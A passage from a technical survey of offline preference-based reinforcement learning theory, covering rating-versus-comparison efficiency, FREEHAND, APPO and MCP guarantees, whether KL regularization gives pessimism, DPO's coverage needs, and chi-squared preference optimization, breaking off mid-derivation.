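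Bias can also slow learning when the data cover every action equally. Ji and colleagues give a lower bound on the loss of order $\bar h^{-1}(\sqrt{V/n})$, where $V$ bounds the variance of the ratings. For $\bar h(r)=r^2$, this bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The rate is slower because a reward gap of 0.1 near the bottom of the scale becomes a gap of 0.01 in the average ratings. It also requires noise that stays large for bad responses. In their worked example, however, the noise is proportional to $r^2$, so it vanishes as the reward goes to zero. A direct calculation shows that picking the action with the highest average rating would then lose only on the order of $1/\sqrt n$.

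With unbiased Bradley-Terry labels, pessimistic MLE has a loss of order $1/\sqrt n$. The comparison with ratings favours preferences partly because it assumes that only ratings are biased. Ji and colleagues therefore also analyse two actions under a model in which labellers compare the distorted rewards $\bar h(r)$. They state that finding the better action then always takes fewer than $0.25\sigma^2$ times as many ratings as comparisons, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings would therefore be at least as efficient whenever $\sigma^2\le4$.

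The factor of 0.25 appears to be wrong. With normal noise, $\sigma^2=1$ and a gap of 1 between the distorted rewards, the probability of choosing the wrong action is 0.95% with 22 ratings (11 for each action) and 1.1% with 21 comparisons. For small gaps, the ratio of ratings to comparisons needed for the same error rate is close to $\sigma^2$, so the two methods are equally efficient at a noise variance of about 1, not 4. Ratings are more efficient if their standard deviation is smaller than the reward gap at which a labeller prefers the better response 73% of the time.

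The qualitative conclusion still holds after this correction, because neither kind of label is better in general. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of preference-based methods that people's comparisons are less biased and less noisy than their ratings. Their theorems don't establish this, and testing it would require collecting ratings and comparisons from the same people on the same responses.

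## General reward classes and comparisons of whole trajectories

Pessimistic MLE's ellipsoidal confidence set relies on linear rewards, and neural networks have no such simple set. Zhan and colleagues instead use the likelihood to decide which reward functions are plausible. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, works with any reward class and with comparisons of whole trajectories. The reward $r(\tau)$ of a trajectory need not be a sum over its steps and could be, for example, a single score for a finished summary. The best action can then depend on everything that came before, so FREEHAND searches over policies that use the whole history.

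### The FREEHAND algorithm

For now, assume that the learner knows the dynamics and can work out which trajectories a policy produces. FREEHAND then has three steps:

1. Fit the maximum likelihood reward $\hat r$ in the class $\mathcal R$.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of the maximum. Call this set $\hat{\mathcal R}$.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a reference distribution $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

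$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\Big\{J_r(\pi)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\Big\},$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the value of $\pi$ under the reward $r$. The subtraction is necessary because comparisons only determine differences in reward.

For a finite class, a short calculation gives the slack. Take any reward function $r$ and divide the probability it assigns to a recorded label by the probability under the true reward. The expected value of this ratio is exactly 1, since

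$$\sum_y P_{r^\star}(y)\,\frac{P_r(y)}{P_{r^\star}(y)}=\sum_y P_r(y)=1.$$

The product of the ratios over $n$ independent labels also has mean 1. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $|\mathcal R|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal R|$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, no function in the class has a log-likelihood more than $\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)$ above the true reward's, and a slack of this size keeps the true reward in the set. For $\delta=0.05$, the slack is 16.8 with a million functions and 30.6 with a trillion. The slack doesn't grow with $n$, but the log-likelihood deficit of a function that predicts the labels badly does, so more data rules out more functions.

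In the four-action example where the greedy policy fails, the wrong label moves $\hat\theta_1$ to about 1.36. The log-likelihood of that label is only 1.09 lower at the true value of −1 than at this estimate. With a slack of 3, the set still contains parameters for which $a_1$ and $a_2$ are worse than $a_3$ by about 1.4, so the algorithm avoids both actions.

### How many comparisons it needs

For any comparator policy $\pi$, Zhan and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

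$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le c\,C_r^\pi\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}(1/n)/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A loss of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore requires on the order of $(C_r^\pi)^2\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}(1/n)/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

$C_r^\pi$ is the pairwise coverage coefficient defined earlier, which measures how wrong a reward function that fits the data can be about the comparator's advantage.

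The bracketing number $\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}(1/n)$ replaces the size of the class when the class is infinite. It is the smallest number of pairs of lower and upper bounds, at most $1/n$ apart, needed to enclose every set of choice probabilities the class can produce. For linear rewards with $d$ features, its logarithm is proportional to $d$ up to a logarithmic factor, and the theorem then gives essentially the same guarantee as pessimistic MLE.

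The factor $\kappa$ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the link function, which converts reward differences into choice probabilities. For the sigmoid, when trajectory rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, $\kappa$ is the factor $1/\gamma$ from pessimistic MLE with exponent $r_{\max}$. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, then $r_{\max}=H$ for a trajectory of $H$ steps, and the factor $\kappa^2$ in the sample size is about 26 for one step and 485 million for ten.

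Each of these factors enters at a separate step of the proof. Every function left in $\hat{\mathcal R}$ predicts the choice probabilities on the data with a mean squared error of order $\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}(1/n)/\delta)/n$. An error in a probability corresponds to an error in a reward difference at most $\kappa$ times as large. The coverage coefficient converts the average error on the data into an error in the comparator's advantage, and the usual argument for lower confidence bounds completes the proof.

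### Why covering each step is not enough

Suppose a treatment has two stages, with drug A or drug B given at each. Only one drug works, and each stage that uses it adds 1 to the reward. Half of the recorded patients received A then B, and the other half received B then A.

| Treatment | In the data | Reward if A works | Reward if B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | half | 1 | 1 |
| B, then A | half | 1 | 1 |
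| A, then A | never | 2 | 0 |
| B, then B | never | 0 | 2 |

Both recorded treatments have a total reward of 1 whichever drug works, so every label is equally likely to favor either treatment. For any policy, the losses in the two cases sum to 2, so the larger is at least 1 however large the sample. Yet each drug appears half the time at each stage, so the per-step density ratio is only 2. If the data recorded a reward for each stage, one patient's data would be enough to identify the drug that works.

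Zhan and colleagues use this construction to prove that per-step coverage is not enough when labellers compare whole trajectories. For any bound $C\ge2$ on the per-step ratio, every learner has a constant expected loss on some problem, no matter how many comparisons it has. For $C$ between 1 and 2, they place the same problem in a state that occurs with probability $C-1$, so the loss is of order $C-1$.

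In this example, FREEHAND keeps both explanations. The worst-case advantage over the data is −1 for giving the same drug twice and 0 for the recorded treatments, so FREEHAND copies the data and loses 1. No algorithm can do better in the worst case.

Offline reinforcement learning often benefits from "stitching", or joining good parts of different trajectories. Here stitching would produce A followed by A, but the labels provide no evidence that this is good. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical version of the problem, in which overestimated step rewards learned from trajectory comparisons lead to over-optimistic stitching.

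Trajectory coverage can also be poor when every trajectory is possible. In the earlier example, the comparator always takes one action, here A, which the data contain half the time at each step. Among 10,000 trajectories, about 5,000 contain A at any given step, but the number that contain A at every step halves with each additional step. The table compares this count with $(C_r^\pi)^2$ when both trajectories and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ come from the same random policy.

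| Steps | Expected all-A trajectories in 10,000 | $(C_r^\pi)^2$, any reward function | $(C_r^\pi)^2$, sums of step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 313 | 15.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 511.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 524,287.5 | 10 |

The trajectory density ratio is again $2^H$. The construction printed in Zhan et al. for this kind of growth omits the comparator's trajectory from the data, which makes the ratio infinite. If the reward can be any function of the trajectory, the squared coefficient is $(2^H-1)/2$. If the reward is a sum over steps, it is only $H/2$, because trajectories that contain A at some steps provide information about the value of A at those steps. The factor $\kappa$ can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

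Additive rewards did not help in the two-drug example because the choices at the two stages were perfectly correlated. Every patient received each drug once, so the comparisons could not show the effect of giving one drug more often. The lower bound thus rules out a guarantee based on per-step coverage alone, but it does not mean that every dataset must contain the comparator's whole trajectory.

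For unrestricted rewards, the dependence on the trajectory ratio is unavoidable, as a second lower bound by Zhan and colleagues shows. In their construction, one trajectory makes up a fraction $1/C$ of the data and has reward $\tfrac12+x$ or $\tfrac12-x$, while all others have reward $\tfrac12$. When $C$ is large, only about $2/C$ of the comparisons are informative. A learner can't reliably detect the sign if $x$ is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, and a wrong choice gives $x$ less reward than the best one. This loss matches FREEHAND's dependence on $C$ and $n$, since $(C_r^\pi)^2$ is at most the trajectory ratio. However, the lower bound doesn't include $\kappa$ or the complexity of the reward class.

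### Unknown dynamics

When the learner doesn't know the dynamics, Zhan and colleagues add a confidence set for the transition probabilities. They fit a transition model at each step to both trajectories in every pair, and keep all models whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum. The policy then maximizes its advantage under the worst combination of a plausible reward function and a plausible transition model. The bound on the loss gains a term of order

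$$H\,r_{\max}\,C_P^\pi\sqrt{\frac{\log(H\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal N_P$ is the bracketing number of the transition class. The coefficient $C_P^\pi$ compares a model's error at the states and actions that the comparator visits with its error on the data. The per-step density ratio is an upper bound on it, so step coverage is enough for this part of the problem. The data show which state follows each action, whereas a label only concerns the whole trajectory.

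An error in the dynamics at any of the $H$ steps can change the estimated reward by up to $r_{\max}$, which explains the first two factors. The term doesn't involve labels, so additional unlabelled trajectories can reduce it. It also weakens the guarantee of doing at least as well as $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, because errors in the transition model can make the learned policy do worse. For a language model that writes a single response, the dynamics are known, because each new token extends the text.

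### Comparisons of single actions

Labellers can also compare two actions in the same state. In the standard model, the probability that they prefer $a_1$ to $a_0$ is

$$\sigma\big(Q_h^\star(s,a_1)-Q_h^\star(s,a_0)\big),$$

where $Q_h^\star(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking $a$ at step $h$ and acting optimally afterwards. A chess expert judges a move in roughly this way, by assuming good play from then on.

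Zhu and colleagues needed coverage of all feature directions here because $Q^\star$ gives no lower bound on the value of a policy that makes further mistakes.

Zhan and colleagues get a guarantee under partial coverage without pessimism. Their algorithm fits the advantages of actions by maximum likelihood and takes the action with the highest estimate. A wrong action can lead to states that the data don't cover, where further mistakes are likely. The proof therefore bounds how often the greedy policy disagrees with the best one in states that the best policy visits. This requires a soft margin, which limits how often another action is almost as good as the best one. For some $\alpha_0>0$ and $\beta>0$, every action $a$ and every $\alpha>0$ must satisfy

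$$\mathbb P_{\pi^\star}\Big(0<Q_h^\star(s_h,\pi^\star(s_h))-Q_h^\star(s_h,a)<\alpha\Big)\le\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha_0}\right)^\beta.$$

The condition leaves out exact ties because they are harmless. Let $E$ be the mean squared error of the estimated advantage differences in the states that the best policy visits. For any threshold $t$, a mistake requires either a gap below $t$, which has probability at most $(t/\alpha_0)^\beta$, or an estimation error of at least $t$, which has probability at most $E/t^2$. Choosing $t$ to balance these two bounds gives a mistake probability of order $E^{\beta/(\beta+2)}$. Since $E$ shrinks like $1/n$, the rates are as follows.

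| $\beta$ | Probability of a gap below $\alpha_0/10$ | Loss shrinks like | Data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 10% | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as much |
| 2 | at most 1% | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| $\infty$ | 0 | $n^{-1}$ | twice as much |

The printed theorem also has a factor $(2/\beta)^{(\beta-2)/(\beta+2)}$, which can't be right. It goes to zero as $\beta$ grows, so with a hard margin the bound would be zero for a dataset of any size. The balancing argument gives a factor that tends to 1 instead.

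The required coverage is still partial. The data must include the states that the best policy visits and compare the best action there with a wide range of alternatives. Zhan and colleagues consider the second condition mild because whoever collects the data can choose which actions to show. Comparing actions also reduces the factor $\kappa$, which now depends on differences in advantage. If a 20-step task has a reward of up to 1 per step but no single action can lower the total reward by more than 2, $\kappa$ falls from about 485 million to 9.5.

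These benefits depend on labellers who can anticipate optimal play. The guarantee also compares the learned policy only with the optimal policy, so if the data don't cover the optimal policy, it gives no guarantee relative to a weaker policy that they do cover.

A result on observed rewards in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) suggests that the margin condition is more than a convenience of the proof. The paper constructs problems in which the learner has only four candidates for $Q^\star$, one of them correct, and the data cover the best policy up to a constant ratio. The learner still needs at least on the order of $\frac1\varepsilon\min\{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|},1/\Delta^2\}$ samples, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best.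 With many states and a tiny gap, a learner can narrow $Q^\star$ down to a few candidates and still be unable to identify a safe policy.

### Why the worst case is hard to compute

For linear rewards, the worst case in the ellipsoid has a formula. For neural networks, finding it means searching through all networks whose likelihood is high enough, and the answer changes with every candidate policy. If the dynamics are unknown, the search must also cover transition models. *Preference Elicitation* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) studies a related setting where the learner uses offline trajectories to decide which comparisons to request. It penalizes each trajectory by the largest disagreement about it between two plausible reward functions, which is also intractable to compute for general classes.

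Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the likelihood constraint with a weighted likelihood term in the objective. One can then alternate gradient steps that improve the policy with steps that make the reward function less favourable to it. Their theorem doesn't cover this version, because a fixed weight may not enforce the same constraint for every policy, and the gradient steps may not find the reward function that is worst for the policy.

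### Replacing the confidence set with a penalty

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, keep a similar objective but change the penalty so that they can prove a guarantee. Their algorithm, APPO, penalizes reward functions for departing from the MLE $\hat r$ on pairs of recorded trajectories. An idealized version of its objective is

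$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)+\lambda E(r)\Big\},$$

$$E(r)=\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1\sim\mu}\Big|\big(r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big)-\big(\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big)\Big|,$$

where $\mu$ is the reference policy that generated the data. Computing $E(r)$ requires trajectories but no labels.

Suppose that the trajectory density ratio of a comparator $\pi$ is at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$. Switching from $\hat r$ to $r$ can then lower its advantage over $\mu$ by at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}E(r)$. If $\lambda\ge C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, the penalty cancels any such reduction, so the comparator's score is just its estimated advantage under $\hat r$. For a policy that produces trajectories missing from the data, the minimization can lower the reward of those trajectories without any penalty. The learned policy has the highest score, and that score is at most its true advantage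 plus $\lambda E(r^\star)$. Together these facts give

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le(C_{\mathrm{tr}}+\lambda)\,E(r^\star).$$

The weight $\lambda$ therefore determines which comparators the guarantee includes. A larger $\lambda$ admits policies with worse coverage but loosens the bound. In their theorem, Kang and Oh set $\lambda$ just above the optimal policy's ratio, but this ratio is unknown in practice.

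APPO alternates between the two sides of the objective for $T$ rounds and returns an even mixture of the resulting policies. It searches over action-value functions instead of rewards so that it doesn't have to run each new policy in the environment. An action-value function gives the expected future reward of each action under the current policy, so it implies a reward at each step, equal to the current value minus the expected value at the next state. APPO computes that expectation with a fitted transition model. The policy's advantage over $\mu$ then becomes an average over recorded states, which APPO can estimate from the data.

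The theorem assumes that the reward and transition classes contain the truth and that the trajectory ratio of the optimal policy is finite. The class $\mathcal F$ of value functions must also contain the value function of every policy under every reward in the class, which is a strong requirement. Up to constants, a loss of $\varepsilon$ then needs

$$n\asymp\frac{C_{\mathrm{tr}}^2\kappa^2H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

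labelled pairs, and a number of unlabelled pairs that grows like $r_{\max}^4H^5\log|\mathcal A|\log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many labels but 16 times as many unlabelled pairs, whereas FREEHAND would need only four times as many of both.

Kang and Oh describe the number of labels APPO needs as matching FREEHAND's. The bounds do match in their dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$, but FREEHAND needs at most on the order of $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ labels, while APPO's bound scales with $C_{\mathrm{tr}}^2$. The difference arises because APPO penalizes the mean absolute error. In the idealized objective, penalizing the root-mean-square error instead would reduce the factor to $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

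### Model-based Conservative Planning

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for a class of value functions. Their algorithm, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), minimizes over the reward function and the transition model together, with a separate penalty on how far each departs from its maximum likelihood fit. It then updates the policy by planning in the resulting model. If the reward and transition classes contain the truth, the loss relative to a comparator $\pi$ after many rounds is at most of order

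$$\kappa\,r_{\max}C_R^\pi\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)}{n}}+r_{\max}H\,(C_P^\pi+M_P)\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C_R^\pi$ and $C_P^\pi$ measure the comparator's coverage for rewards and transitions, in terms of average absolute errors. All the data requirements grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which improves on APPO's $1/\varepsilon^4$ for unlabelled trajectories.

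The quantity $M_P$ limits this improvement. It measures how poorly the data cover the worst-covered policy that the algorithm goes through during training. Training starts from a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, which may visit many states that the data lack. In those states the minimization can choose an inaccurate transition model with little penalty, which makes $M_P$ large. Wang and Zhou present the result as a guarantee under partial coverage and acknowledge that the sequence of policies matters, but a bound that contains $M_P$ is not a pure single-policy guarantee. The theorem's penalty weight for transitions also depends on $M_P$, which nobody can know before running the algorithm.

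They criticize APPO for handling only finite classes, but Kang and Oh state that standard covering arguments extend their result to infinite classes. The clearer difference is that APPO needs a rich class of value functions, while MCP needs coverage of its own training policies.

Known structure in the dynamics can reduce the transition coefficients. In a factored model, each state variable depends on only a few others, so the data need to cover only combinations of those few. With twenty binary variables that each depend on two others, the data must cover four combinations per variable and action, compared with about a million complete states. Wang and Zhou prove a similar refinement for dynamics that are linear in known features with Gaussian noise.

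### Results on simulated robot tasks

Both algorithms have neural-network versions, which were tested on eight Meta-World tasks with a simulated robot arm. Kang and Oh used 500 or 1,000 labelled pairs of 25-step segments. They generated each label from the true reward and recorded a tie if the segments' total rewards differed by 12.5 or less, so the labels had none of the random noise that the theory assumes. They chose datasets on which offline algorithms fail when the reward is wrong, because on other datasets such algorithms can sometimes succeed even with a wrong reward by staying close to good data.

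The table gives success rates in percent with 1,000 labels. The baseline, MR, applies a standard offline algorithm to an ordinary learned reward and does not penalize uncertainty about that reward.

| Task | MR | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 8.5 | 59.0 | 62.9 |
| Button press with wall | 0.5 | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| Box close | 27.0 | 34.2 | 10.5 |
| Dial turn | 69.4 | 81.4 | 48.4 |
| Sweep | 87.5 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
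| Sweep into | 26.0 | 18.2 | 34.1 |
| Drawer open | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Lever pull | 89.0 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
| Mean | 50.8 | 56.1 | 53.6 |

Pessimism about the reward helps a lot on the button tasks and hurts a lot on the sweep task. Wang and Zhou report that MCP has the best average rank over both dataset sizes, at 2.25 against 2.81 for APPO. But APPO has the higher mean success rate at both sizes, and with 500 labels MCP's mean of 48.7% is slightly below MR's 49.2%. The results also vary a lot between runs. On the button task with a wall, the standard deviation is 18 percentage points for APPO over five runs and 15 for MCP over three. *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, which proposes fitting a value function directly to preferences, lists unstable training and high variance among the weaknesses of some existing methods.

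The practical algorithms also differ from the ones in the theorems. APPO's neural version replaces the transition model with the observed next state, and its penalty weight is fixed rather than based on coverage. MCP's performance depends on its weights in some tasks, such as "sweep into", where raising the weight on the reward penalty from 0.3 to 10 lowered the success rate from 34% to 20%.

Wang and Zhou also removed each penalty in turn on the lever task, and the algorithm then made little progress. They conclude that the penalties prevent over-optimistic policies. However, setting the reward penalty to zero makes the algorithm more pessimistic, because the minimization can then choose any reward function in the class, regardless of the labels. The experiment shows that the worst case has to stay close to the data, but a test of whether pessimism helps would compare MCP with the same planner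 using the maximum likelihood reward and transition model.

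## Whether KL regularization provides pessimism

Developers who fine-tune a language model rarely search for a worst-case reward function. They usually take the fitted reward $\hat r$ at face value and penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r(s,a)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

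Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is both the policy that generated the comparisons and the policy that the KL penalty keeps training near, and $\beta>0$ is the weight of that penalty. If the penalty were at least as large as the possible error in a policy's estimated value, the objective would be a lower confidence bound and the usual argument for pessimism would apply. We judge policies by true reward alone, so the KL penalty matters only if it helps achieve high true reward. Guarantees can be stronger if staying near the reference policy is part of the goal.

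### The penalized objective and DPO

The policy that maximizes the objective has a closed form:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat r(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A large $\beta$ leaves the reference policy almost unchanged, and a small one gives nearly all the probability to the response with the highest estimated reward.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula to train the policy without a separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives

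$$\hat r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. If $a_+$ is the preferred response and $a_-$ the rejected one, maximum likelihood becomes

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_+^i\mid s^i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_+^i\mid s^i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_-^i\mid s^i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_-^i\mid s^i)}\right).$$

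When the policy class contains exactly the policies that the closed form produces from a reward class $\mathcal R$, DPO gives the same result as fitting a reward in $\mathcal R$ by maximum likelihood and then solving the penalized objective. In that case, any weakness of the KL penalty is also a weakness of DPO.

### Two views of the penalty

Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism. They suggest that the regularization in InstructGPT keeps the policy within the coverage of the data, but they do not prove a theorem to that effect.

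Their four-action example shows that the argument depends on the reference policy. Nearly all the recorded responses in that example are the two harmful ones, $a_1$ and $a_2$, so a KL penalty towards the distribution of recorded responses can't prevent the failure. After the wrong label, the policy still almost always picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least about 1.

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak even when the reference policy covers a good comparator, because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, while the possible error in the reward estimate grows much faster.

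### How large the error can be

Suppose the reference policy gives some response with probability $10^{-6}$, and a new policy gives it with probability 0.1 and scales down the other responses in proportion. The KL divergence is

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.999999}\approx1.06,$$

while the averaged density ratio is

$$C^\pi=0.1\times\frac{0.1}{10^{-6}}+0.9\times\frac{0.9}{0.999999}\approx10{,}001.$$

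Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward estimate under the reference policy, after subtracting the mean error at each prompt. As shown earlier for the greedy policy, the error in a policy's estimated advantage over the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi-1}$, and some error function reaches this bound. The table gives the bound for $\varepsilon=0.001$ when the new policy gives the rare response 10% of the time.

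| Reference probability | KL divergence | $C^\pi$ | Largest error in the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.14 | 1.8 | 0.0009 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.60 | 101 | 0.010 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.06 | 10,001 | 0.10 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 1.52 | 1,000,001 | 1.0 |

Each time the reference probability falls by a factor of 100, the KL divergence rises by about 0.46, but the possible error becomes ten times as large. For the KL penalty to match the error, $\beta$ would have to be 0.006 in the first row and 0.66 in the last. A $\beta$ large enough for the last row would keep the policy from learning much about well-covered responses.

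The chi-squared divergence does not have this problem. Since $C^\pi-1=2D_{\chi^2}$, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives, for every policy and every $\beta>0$,

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\le\;\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

A chi-squared penalty therefore bounds the error, up to a remainder that doesn't depend on the policy. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=0.001$, the remainder is only 0.0005.

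### What the KL penalty does guarantee

The KL penalty still gives some protection. If the estimated rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the closed form never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. The error in the learned policy's advantage is then at most $\varepsilon e^{R/(2\beta)}$, and so is the error for the policy that would be optimal under the true reward and the same penalty. Comparing the two policies gives, for any comparator $\pi$,

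$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2\varepsilon e^{R/(2\beta)}+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The only coverage term is the comparator's KL divergence, so the guarantee requires only single-policy coverage. However, the exponential makes the bound shrink slowly. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, then $\beta$ can fall no faster than about $R/\log n$, so the second term shrinks only like $1/\log n$.

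Suppose $R=1$ and the policy always gives the occasional response from the earlier example, which has a reference probability of 0.099. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 2.3, so bringing the second term down to 0.1 requires $\beta\approx0.043$, which makes $e^{R/\beta}$ about 11 billion. The sample size in this bound is proportional to $e^{R/\beta}$, whereas in a bound based on chi-squared pessimism it would be proportional to $C^\pi=10.1$.

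A construction by Huang and colleagues shows that the logarithm is not just an artefact of this calculation. It has two equally common prompts, with four responses to each. The reference policy gives $a_0$ half the time, $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/(2n)$ each, and $a_3$ otherwise. At the first prompt, $a_0$ has a small reward, $\zeta=\log2/(2\log n)$, and the others have reward 0. At the second prompt, $a_0$ has reward $\tfrac12$, one of $a_1$ and $a_2$ has reward 1, and the other two responses have reward 0. The reward class contains two functions, which differ only in whether $a_1$ or $a_2$ has reward 1.

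The comparator always gives $a_0$ and has a density ratio of only 2. But with probability between 6% (for $n=2$) and about 13.5% (for large $n$), neither $a_1$ nor $a_2$ appears in any of the $n$ comparisons. Both reward functions then fit equally well, and the MLE may be the wrong one. The proof assumes that ties are broken in favor of the wrong function, but any fixed tie-breaking rule selects the wrong function when the other one is true.

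If the MLE is wrong, no $\beta$ works well at both prompts:

- If $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$, the KL-penalized policy gives the overvalued response at the second prompt at least as often as $a_0$. The loss stays above a constant.
- If $\beta\ge1/(2\log n)$, the policy gives $a_0$ at most two thirds of the time at the first prompt, because its advantage $\zeta$ is too small relative to the penalty. The average loss is at least $\zeta/6\approx0.058/\log n$.

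Both prompts are necessary, because with the second alone, $\beta=1/\log n$ gives a loss of about $1/\sqrt n$. The construction also depends on $n$, and its losses can be small. With 10,000 comparisons, the best $\beta$ gives a loss of about 0.013. The result concerns how slowly the loss shrinks, and it doesn't imply that a well-tuned KL penalty does badly on every dataset.

### The coverage that DPO requires

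Guarantees for DPO usually involve the worst-covered policy in the class. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, state one in which the loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\max_{\pi\in\Pi}C^\pi\cdot\frac{R^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

They measure this loss in reward minus the KL penalty. A guarantee for true reward has to add $\beta$ times the comparator's KL divergence.

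Huang and colleagues cite Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage*, for the claim that DPO needs all-policy coverage. A small example shows why covering only the comparator policy isn't enough. Suppose a prompt has three responses, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and C a probability of 0.1%. The dataset contains comparisons of A with B but none with C. One policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 66%, 33% and 1%, and another gives them 0.66%, 0.33% and 99%. The ratio of A to B is the same in both, so DPO assigns them the same loss.

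Bounding the rewards does not necessarily exclude the second policy. With $\beta=0.05$, that policy corresponds to a reward for C about 0.56 higher than the reward for A, which is possible if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The KL term in the original objective does not exclude it either, because the policy is optimal for that objective if C's reward is that high.

The same effect may explain why, in practice, DPO can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, which Viano and colleagues call likelihood displacement. Suppose the MLE overvalues $a_2$ in the second prompt of the construction above, with $n=10$ and $\beta=0.2$. DPO then lowers the probability of both responses in the data, $a_0$ from 50% to 44% and $a_3$ from 40% to 3%, and raises the probability of the unseen $a_2$ from 5% to 53%.

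### Chi-squared Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues change the penalty so that a similar method has a guarantee under single-policy coverage. Their algorithm, Chi-squared Preference Optimization (chiPO), is based on the objective

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)]-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The chi-squared term provides the pessimism, and the KL term keeps every response's probability positive because the KL term's slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. A chi-squared penalty alone can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the reward can then no longer be recovered from the policy.

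In terms of the density ratio $z=\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$, the two divergences together are the average under the reference policy of

$$f(z)=\tfrac12(z-1)^2+z\log z,\qquad\text{with}\qquad f'(z)=z+\log z.$$

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$r(s,a)=\beta\,\phi\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)+c(s),\qquad\phi(z)=z+\log z,$$

where $c(s)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry likelihood gives the chiPO objective:

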